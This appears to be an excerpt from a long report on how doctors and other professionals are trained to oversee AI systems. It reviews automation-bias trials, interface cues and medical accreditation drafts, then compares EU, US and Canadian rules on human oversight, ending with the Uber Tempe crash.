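British mammogram readers have to take a test of difficult cases twice a year, but most doctors who use AI take no comparable test. A doctor can describe a patient's symptoms to a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT that generates text) and act on its fluent answer, although nobody has checked whether she can tell a good answer from a bad one. Accreditation bodies have begun to rewrite their standards. Researchers have tested how trained doctors respond to wrong advice, but have done much less to find out whether the training helped.

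### What the rules require

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits American medical schools that award the MD degree. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but a school has to meet the committee's standards to keep it. The draft standards for 2028–29, in LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), would require the curriculum to cover "understanding the appropriate use of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" in diagnosis and treatment, alongside subjects such as end-of-life care.

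This is not yet binding. The committee plans to publish the final standards in March 2027 and apply them from 1 July 2028. Public comment has closed on the standard that mentions AI, and AAIM's *LCME Comment Period on Proposed Changes to Functions and Structure* (2026) gave 22 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on the others.

Even when the rule takes effect, a school could probably satisfy it with a few lectures, because it requires understanding rather than performance. Another part of the draft requires schools to write objectives with results they can assess. A demanding school could therefore require students to reject a wrong AI diagnosis when the blood tests contradict it, and fail those who don't, but the draft leaves that choice to the school. The draft would pass the first of the five tests for a formal curriculum, since accreditation would depend on the teaching, but its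 wording on AI does not require practice with a failing machine or retesting after graduation.

Graduates then spend several years in residency, the supervised hospital training that prepares them for independent practice. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residencies, proposed a major revision of its common rules on 8 September 2026. The proposed *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (ACGME, 2026) would take effect on 1 July 2028, and comments are open until 23 October 2026.

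In *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education*, published in February 2026, Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane were still proposing that the ACGME add AI skills to its milestones, the stages residencies use to judge a trainee's progress. They describe existing teaching as a patchwork, with most programmes offering occasional lectures or optional workshops at best. Their framework would have every resident learn to evaluate an AI tool much as doctors evaluate a new drug. For a tool meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, residents would ask which patients the developer tested it on, how often it misses cases and whether it improves patients' outcomes. They would also regularly practise finding errors in AI output. No residency has to adopt the framework, and Mahmud and colleagues warn that many of the doctors who would teach it have no formal AI training themselves.

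Radiologists have used AI longer than most specialists, but their training in it also rests partly on recommendations. Carriero, Cannella and colleagues (2025), in *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*, report that the European Society of Radiology's training curriculum recommends teaching the basic principles of AI tools during general training and their clinical uses during specialisation. In practice, they say, radiologists learn about AI mostly from conferences, journals, online courses and workshops run by the companies that sell the software. These companies have commercial reasons to teach doctors how to use their products, but little reason to teach them how the products fail.

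### How many doctors have taken a course

*Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Alati, Pigné and colleagues, 2026) reports on a French survey of health professionals and students. Only 90 of the 1,366 people who answered the question about AI-specific training (6.6%) had received any, while 920 of 1,175 (78.3%) wanted some. More than half of those who answered a question about their work already used AI at least rarely.

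The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform for health workers between December 2024 and March 2025 and could not calculate a response rate, so the sample may not represent the French health service. More people may have taken a course since then. But Alati and colleagues cite other surveys that also found low rates of training. Among 165 young French paediatricians, 5% had received AI training and 87% thought it necessary. Among 939 Pakistani students in health subjects, 11.8% had received formal training.

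French respondents who had taken a course were more confident about using AI for diagnosis. But confidence is not a reliable guide to skill, since the programmers in the first section were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed.

The courses mostly teach general knowledge about AI. Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues (2026), in *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, reviewed 20 studies and found that AI literacy was the most frequently mentioned competency. Simulations, workshops and projects were consistently associated with good educational results. However, those results ranged from clinical decision-making to student engagement, so a course could count as a success without making anyone better at catching errors.

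Medical educators have no agreed assessment for certifying that a learner can use AI safely, and they measure susceptibility to automation bias inconsistently, according to Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*. A school that wanted to test for this skill would therefore have to devise much of the test itself. Patil and colleagues suggest three kinds of examination. In the first, students show that they can reason without AI. In the second, they may use AI to draft or revise their work, but they must disclose this and show their reasoning. In the third, they must find the false statements in AI output, check the output against guidelines and explain how it changed their thinking. A school could not rely on one kind alone, because a student could reason well unaided and still miss the AI's false statements.

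### Simulators without the AI

Medicine already has a good model for this kind of practice. Anaesthetists depend on machines that breathe for the patient and sound alarms, and for decades they have rehearsed emergencies on computer-controlled mannequins. The instructor can make the mannequin's blood pressure collapse or its oxygen supply fail while the anaesthetist works with a team and the usual equipment. Afterwards, the group discusses what each person noticed, said and did. The designers borrowed from airlines' crew resource management training, and hospitals use similar exercises to teach surgical and emergency teams to share information and challenge each other.

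These exercises include time pressure, equipment that fails and an instructor who watches what people do, all of which AI courses usually lack. Whether a doctor has to attend, and whether she can fail, depends on her country, specialty and hospital. The equipment failures in these exercises tend to be easier to notice than AI errors. A disconnected breathing tube sets off an alarm or leaves the patient visibly short of oxygen, but a wrong AI diagnosis can look just like a right one.

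Instructors could add wrong AI advice to the same exercises. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations that include deliberate AI errors. It also recommends that doctors assess the patient before they see the AI's advice, check systematically for contradictions, and pause if the advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside.

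Suppose the mannequin represents a patient with sepsis whose lungs are filling with fluid, and the AI recommends another litre of fluid by drip. The trainee first listens to the chest and decides what she would do. She then reads the recommendation, notices that it conflicts with the crackling she heard, and stops to work out why. The instructor records whether she gave the fluid. In another session the AI recommends fluid for a patient who needs it, so that a trainee who has learned only to refuse the AI's advice will fail.

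*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise to test whether doctors who already work with AI can recognise mistakes in its advice. Both proposals fit the Berlin finding that people learn to catch a failure by experiencing one, but neither is a trial showing that the exercise works on doctors.

### How much experience protects a reader

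Hospitals could rely on senior doctors to supervise AI without special training if knowing medicine well were enough. The best-known test of this idea is a mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

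| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists less careful, since in the Berlin experiments a single failure at the start made people more careful later.

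The table probably overstates the harm that the wrong suggestions did, because correct suggestions also help. Suppose a radiologist working alone would rate 60% of the mammograms correctly. Correct suggestions raise her accuracy to 80%, and wrong ones lower it to 40%. The difference is 40 points, but the wrong suggestions account for only 20. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI.

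A later experiment with X-ray images recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than the differences among the radiologists. But the tasks were different, and having to answer first may have protected people, as some research on time pressure suggests.

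Seniority also helped in an experiment where residents read written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that the more senior residents' odds of automation bias were less than a tenth of the junior residents' odds. Only about 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions rather than images, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

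AI can also change a doctor's confidence without changing her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents reading mammograms. Those who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An examiner who looked only at the ratings would miss this, but a resident who has become more certain without looking at the image again has less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

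Carriero and colleagues cite a French survey on software that automatically outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy. A third of the young radiation oncologists who responded suggested that only senior doctors use it, so that trainees would not neglect anatomy. This would protect trainees' learning, but senior doctors would still need to learn how the software fails. The very experienced radiologists knew a great deal about mammograms but had no practice in rejecting advice from the system they were using.

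### Twenty hours of training

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions (Qazi and colleagues, 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

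Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with no planted errors and 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with flawed advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for those with error-free advice.

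These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on each of the other three cases was between 23 and 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include physicians who never saw the errors.

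On the other hand, part of the difference may again come from the loss of correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone would still be compared with one who had received correct advice from ChatGPT. An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests such help can be large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians, all with AI training, completed up to six cases each. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%.

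The 14-point difference therefore fairly measures what a hospital loses when usually good advice is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often physicians abandoned their own correct diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. If they are right, 20 hours of training did not remove that bias.

The trial cannot show that the training had no effect, because every physician had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. The course prevented almost half of the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, and none of it if they would have lost 14.

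What the physicians practised in training also matters. Participants needed at least ten hours of structured instruction with hands-on practice, according to *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, Find Trial's copy of the trial's registration. Hands-on practice with a model that mostly gives good answers can teach people to trust it. If the course told physicians that models make mistakes but rarely had them find one, it was closer to the warning in the Berlin experiments than to the practice, which worked better.

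The model in the trial is now old, but this matters less because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The frequency of errors is harder to apply to a hospital. Half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained an error, and a good current model would presumably be wrong much less often on ordinary cases. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so physicians might handle occasional errors worse than they handled the frequent ones in the trial.

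### Why doctors also need to accept good advice

The earlier Pakistani trial also showed that the language model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. These physicians evidently did not use some of its good advice, or asked questions that did not bring it out. A course on automation bias could easily overlook this result.

The same trial is weak evidence for the value of training because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, not the course. They nevertheless concluded that it showed a critical need for AI education. The result does contrast with that of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Training may explain the difference, but so may the physicians,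 the cases or the model. The Pakistani physicians without AI also scored so low that they had a lot of room for improvement.

Doctors can be too sceptical of AI as well as too trusting. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that, in endoscopy for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to fix a mistake after seeing a correct suggestion.

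Doctors can reject an AI's advice more often without supervising it better. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of ear images in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. In the 499 cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted its recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

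Professors rejected the AI in 34% of their disagreements with it, compared with 16% for senior residents. The professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, and the senior residents in 14 of 30. These numbers are too small to rank the two groups, but they suggest that the groups differed mainly in response bias, like Ana and Ben in the section on planted errors.

A course therefore has to teach doctors to tell good advice from bad, and they may not notice when they get it wrong. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The chatbot helped 65 students and made 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did, so they knew it had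 changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped.

All the students had heard the lecture, so this study doesn't show the lecture's effect either. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining teaching about AI's limits with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. The discussion seems essential, because a student misled by the chatbot has no other way of finding out.

If doctors answer questions before and after seeing an AI's advice, researchers can measure how often they adopt correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians and 736 answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. Those who were wrong at first adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted its wrong advice 64.6%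 of the time. By measuring both rates before and after a course, an instructor could tell whether it had improved physicians' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

### Warning lights, citations and explanations

Designers can change what appears on the screen instead of training doctors to be more careful. The Pakistani group tried this approach in its next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The trial tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

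Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations. The second was a score for the recommendation on the current case, based on the average of three language models from different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or very small.

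This gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to wrong advice in the 2025 trial, but the comparison means little because the two trials used different physicians, models and versions of the advice. The new trial also did not compare interface design with training. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating content, so the cues improved the performance of people who had already taken a course. The cues might help untrained physicians more, because those physicians have more to gain, or less, because they don't know what to do when the light turns red.

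A cue has a clear advantage over a course because it appears at every decision, whereas a lesson from last year may have faded. A case-specific cue also gives a physician information that training in scepticism could not. For example, she learns from a red light that other models disagree with the recommendation.

This is also the weakness of the traffic light. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. In real use, models that learned from similar text may all make the same mistake about an unusual disease, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A physician who had come to rely on the light might not check the diagnosis, because the light would appear to confirm ChatGPT's advice.

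The general cue about average accuracy doesn't have this problem, but physicians can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. The treatment group saw both cues, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some additions to the screen make supervision worse. In the study of 46 physicians, participants accepted the model's advice more often when a citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% of the time without one, and they resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians apparently judged for themselves whether a citation supported the advice, and someone already inclined to believe an answer may judge its source more favorably. Even so, doctors might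 treat references added to make checking easier as proof that somebody had already checked the answer.

Explanations have a similar record. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate when shown predictions from a systematically biased model, and standard explanations of how the model reached its predictions did not prevent this. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial, with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A fluent explanation makes an answer more believable to beginners without helping them test it independently.

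The traffic light may have worked better because it gave a second opinion, whereas an explanation comes from the same model as the answer. If so, hospitals should prefer cues based on separate evidence, such as a test result that contradicts the diagnosis. They would still need to train doctors in what the cue means and when it will be wrong. Pilots, for example, get automatic warnings about speed and altitude but still have to learn what to do when the sensors that trigger those warnings fail.

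### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to take or not take an AI course and then counted how many of the AI's errors they caught. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, a study of general practitioners and internists, came closer than most to evaluating a course. It reports that participants scored higher on test cases when they used AI with the guidance of a tailored course. But it compared the same doctors before and after, with no control group, so the improvement could have come from the AI alone. The researchers considered adding a group that used AI without the course but judged it impractical, because they expected few doctors to complete long tests without learning something in return.

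A waiting list would solve that problem. Researchers could promise the course to every doctor, choose at random who takes it first, and test everyone before the second group starts. Both groups would record their own answers to the same cases, then see the same advice, some of it wrong. The researchers would count how many wrong recommendations each group rejected and how many correct ones it accepted.

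The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose untrained doctors catch 50% of the planted errors and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 70%. The formula in the section on planted errors gives about 90 errors for each group. If every doctor meets three, as in the Pakistani trials, each group needs about 30 doctors. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because a doctor who misses one error is more likely to miss another, so three errors shown to one doctor provide less information than three shown to different doctors. The 2026 trial recruited 72 physicians in total, which is close to the number required.

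With about twice as many doctors, the same trial could also compare training with interface design. One group would get the course, another the traffic light, a third both and a fourth neither. Some of the errors should be ones the traffic light misses, to show whether doctors who took the course still check when the light is green. The researchers should test everybody again six months later without a refresher, because an effective interface would probably still help by then, but nobody knows whether the benefits of the course would last.

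## What the law asks of people who oversee AI

Governments already require employers to train people who oversee AI, although nobody has shown that a course makes doctors better at catching an AI's errors. The EU's AI Act covers companies and public bodies, while an American memorandum and a Canadian directive cover government departments. All three let the employer decide most of what the training includes.

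### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and a recruiter at the chain oversees the system. The Act classes recruitment systems like this one as high-risk.

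As amended, Article 4 requires both companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), whether or not their AI systems are high-risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A recruiter could meet this definition and still not recognise when an AI system has ranked candidates badly.

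Article 14 mainly concerns the software company, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must allow the recruiter to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. These abilities closely match the steps of supervision described in the first section. The design must also help her "remain aware of the possible tendency" to trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

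Making people aware that a system can be wrong does not always stop them from following its errors. The Berlin students followed a false diagnosis despite a warning. The software company might try to satisfy Article 14's awareness requirement with an on-screen notice that rankings can be wrong. Having the recruiter assess an application before she sees its ranking would probably help her more, but the Act does not require this.

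Article 26 applies to the supermarket chain, which must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Only this article requires the overseer to be competent. Support also matters, because authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case from the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

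The chain must also follow the system's instructions for use, which have to describe the human oversight measures. The software company could therefore write training into the instructions, for example by telling customers to have recruiters practise on 30 applications that the system ranked wrongly. But it has a commercial reason not to, since onerous instructions could put customers off.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because two-person crews in an earlier experiment missed as many automation errors as individuals did. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

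### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 4 and postponed the high-risk duties. The old Article 4 required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". This set a goal, though a company could do its best and still have employees who understood little. An inspector could have asked the supermarket chain what level its recruiters needed and why it believed they had reached it. Now the chain only has to show that it supported their learning, and a single webinar might be enough.

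In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators justify the change by saying that a strict obligation would not suit every kind of company and would burden smaller ones in particular. They mention data on this burden but give no figures. They also argue that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies regardless of legal duties and penalties. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the online learning platform AI Campus called the change pragmatic and welcomed that the duty had survived at all.

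The case for softening Article 4 is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but weaker for people who oversee high-risk systems. Companies that already prioritize training these people don't need a law, and the others now have less reason to start. In principle, Article 26 still protects against this because it requires overseers to be competent and trained. But it does not apply yet, so the softened Article 4 is the only one of the three duties now in force.

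Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will apply from 2 August 2028. A listed system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the supermarket chain bought an unchanged older system in 2027, it might never have to meet Article 26 for that system.

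The legislators blame the delay partly on technical standards that were not ready and on national authorities that countries were slow to set up. These are good reasons to postpone Article 14, because a software company needs to know what to build, but they justify postponing Article 26 less well, since a supermarket chain can have its recruiters practise rejecting bad rankings of applicants without a technical standard.

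The amendment requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and a board of national representatives to recommend ways to promote AI literacy, including common objectives. These objectives will probably be general, since one of the frameworks the preamble suggests as a model is for primary and secondary schools.

Data protection law already addresses some of the same issues. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 on human intervention in automated decisions that significantly affect people. It calls for comprehensive training, manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions and continuing measurement of how the oversight works. A Dutch recruiter might therefore benefit from more specific expectations than Article 4 sets, well before Article 26 applies.

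### The American memorandum

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding an official who approves whatever the system recommends.

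Agencies must periodically train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. The training has to prepare them to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. It should also be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI literacy would not be enough. But each agency decides how often to train people, and the memorandum doesn't specify a course length, a pass mark or what operators must demonstrate when assessed. An agency could therefore assess operators by planting wrong outputs and counting how many they catch, or by giving them a short quiz.

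Under the memorandum, an agency need not require human approval for an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, but it must still arrange suitable oversight. Bainbridge likewise argued against waiting for a person when failures develop within seconds.

An agency that does not follow the required practices must safely stop using the AI. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that agencies had a year to show they were complying. That deadline passed in April 2026. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The rules also exempt small pilot programmes and the intelligence agencies.

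Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, which can show which agencies have waived the training requirement but not whether training at the others is effective. There appears to be no public count of how many agencies have trained and assessed their operators as the memorandum requires.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019 and required new systems to comply from April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make it, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

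Before using a system, a Canadian federal department answers a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level depends on factors such as the effect on people's economic interests and how long the effect lasts. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says that carrying out the required safeguards doesn't lower the level, so a department cannot use one safeguard as a reason to drop the training.

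The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no training at Level I and only documentation about the system at Level II. At Level III, employees also had to complete training courses. At Level IV, where decisions often have irreversible effects, the training had to be recurring and the department had to have a way to verify that people had completed it. A person had to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

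Matching training to risk in this way is sensible, but even at the strictest level, the only check was whether people had finished the course. An official could complete it every year without having to reject a wrong recommendation.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed training every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions about an automated decision system. It also proposed that departments record each time a person overrides the system and use the records to find and correct problems. These records would be useful if someone also checked which overrides were right. The government has since amended the directive, so the details may have changed.

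Button, a consultancy that helps governments comply, says departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the amended directive. It is unclear how many met that deadline. Button also points out that no independent body enforces the directive or verifies the impact levels, and that the directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, a large user of automated decisions. Under the 2023 rules, a department that scored its own system at Level II instead of Level III would have avoided both the compulsory courses and the requirement that a human make the final decision.

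### The five tests

The table checks each set of rules against the first section's five tests for a formal curriculum. For Canada, it uses the strictest level in the 2023 version.

| | Required by a rule | Objectives about supervising | Practice with failures | Test that people can fail | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly | No | No | No |
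| US memorandum | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, at intervals the agency chooses |
| Canada, Level IV | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes, with no interval stated |

The entries for objectives are "partly" because the rules describe what overseers should be able to do but do not define tasks with standards to meet. For example, Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to detect anomalies, but does not specify which ones or how quickly. The American memorandum also gets a "partly" for its test because it requires an assessment but not a pass mark.

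None of the rules specifies a number of training hours or requires people to practise while the machine fails. An employer could build an excellent programme by adding what the rules leave out, but it could also comply with much less, especially under Article 4. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. It requires trained operators but no common examination, whereas nuclear operators must pass one to get a licence.

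### The missing standard

A technical standard could supply some of this content without a change in the law. Under the AI Act, companies can follow official European standards to show that their high-risk systems comply. European standards bodies have been working on human oversight, but there does not yet appear to be a finished standard that an employer could use to train overseers. Orrick calls technical standards a major challenge in implementing the Act and reports that the Commission must now request unified standards that cover both the Act and existing product laws.

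Even a finished standard may not help the recruiter much. The preamble to the 2026 amendment describes the delayed standards as technical solutions for providers, so they will probably focus on building systems that people can oversee. A standard might specify what the ranking system must display and how the stop button works, but leave the supermarket chain to decide what its recruiters should practise.

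### How much the law should specify

Oversight jobs vary so much that a single detailed syllabus would fit few of them. A system that ranks job applicants fails differently from one that looks for tumours, and the Berlin experiments suggest that people need separate practice for each kind of failure. A list of failures in a law would soon go out of date because AI systems change quickly. Detailed requirements can also do harm, which is why the FAA advises airlines against monthly quotas for flying by hand. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends tailoring oversight to the context and risk, with lighter oversight where the risk is low.

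But the same checklist calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high, and a vague duty makes such oversight hard to enforce. If the law requires only "necessary" training, an employer can decide that half an hour is enough, and an inspector has no agreed standard for challenging that decision. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for safeguards for advanced AI comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

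The EU already sets detailed training rules for some people who supervise automation, such as airport screeners. But detailed rules are easier to write for screeners, who all do much the same job with similar equipment, than for everyone who oversees high-risk AI.

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by prescribing how employers develop their training instead of what it contains, as the NRC does with its systems approach. The supermarket chain would first have to work out how its ranking system fails and what a recruiter needs to do about it. It would then write objectives, have recruiters practise on wrong rankings, and decide before each test how many wrong rankings they must catch and how many correct ones they may reject. A hospital following the same steps would develop a very different course.

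The drawback is that an employer will set itself an easy test unless somebody checks its work. The NRC can approve examinations because it oversees a limited number of plants, but no authority could approve a separate examination for every company that uses high-risk AI. Regulators could instead inspect a sample of employers and require advance approval only for the most dangerous uses. They could choose those uses by Canada's impact levels, if someone other than the department checks the score.

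## AI-assisted jobs with no standard programme

There is no common syllabus or examination against which a regulator could compare most of the training that employers give people to oversee AI. The table covers five jobs with this problem and gives a rough guide to what the supervisor has to notice in each one and how long she has to act.

| Job | What the supervisor must catch | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
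| Test driver or remote operator of a self-driving vehicle | A hazard that the vehicle has missed or misjudged | Seconds |
| Police officer using face recognition | A lookalike whom the software offers as a match | Usually hours or days |
| Official deciding cases with a risk score | A score based on wrong or missing facts | Often minutes, depending on the caseload |
| Security analyst | A real attack sorted as harmless, or harmless activity sorted as an attack | Minutes, or none if the software acts first |
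| Software engineer supervising AI agents | Work that looks finished but is wrong | No fixed limit, but more work keeps arriving |

### Test drivers and the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings.

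The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier movements, so it didn't correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, without warning the driver during that second. When the delay ended, about 0.2 seconds remained before impact.

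The driver looked down towards a phone streaming a television show about six seconds before the crash, and looked up about one second before it. Uber's procedures required drivers to watch the road and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

The NTSB also found that the driver's experience and her knowledge of the automated system were not factors, so a course on how the system worked would probably not have prevented the crash. It gave the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had stopped putting a second person in each car, it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver, and it switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while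 Uber's software was driving.

Uber already had plenty of real incidents on which to base realistic training. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, its test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Most were minor, but in one case a driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision.

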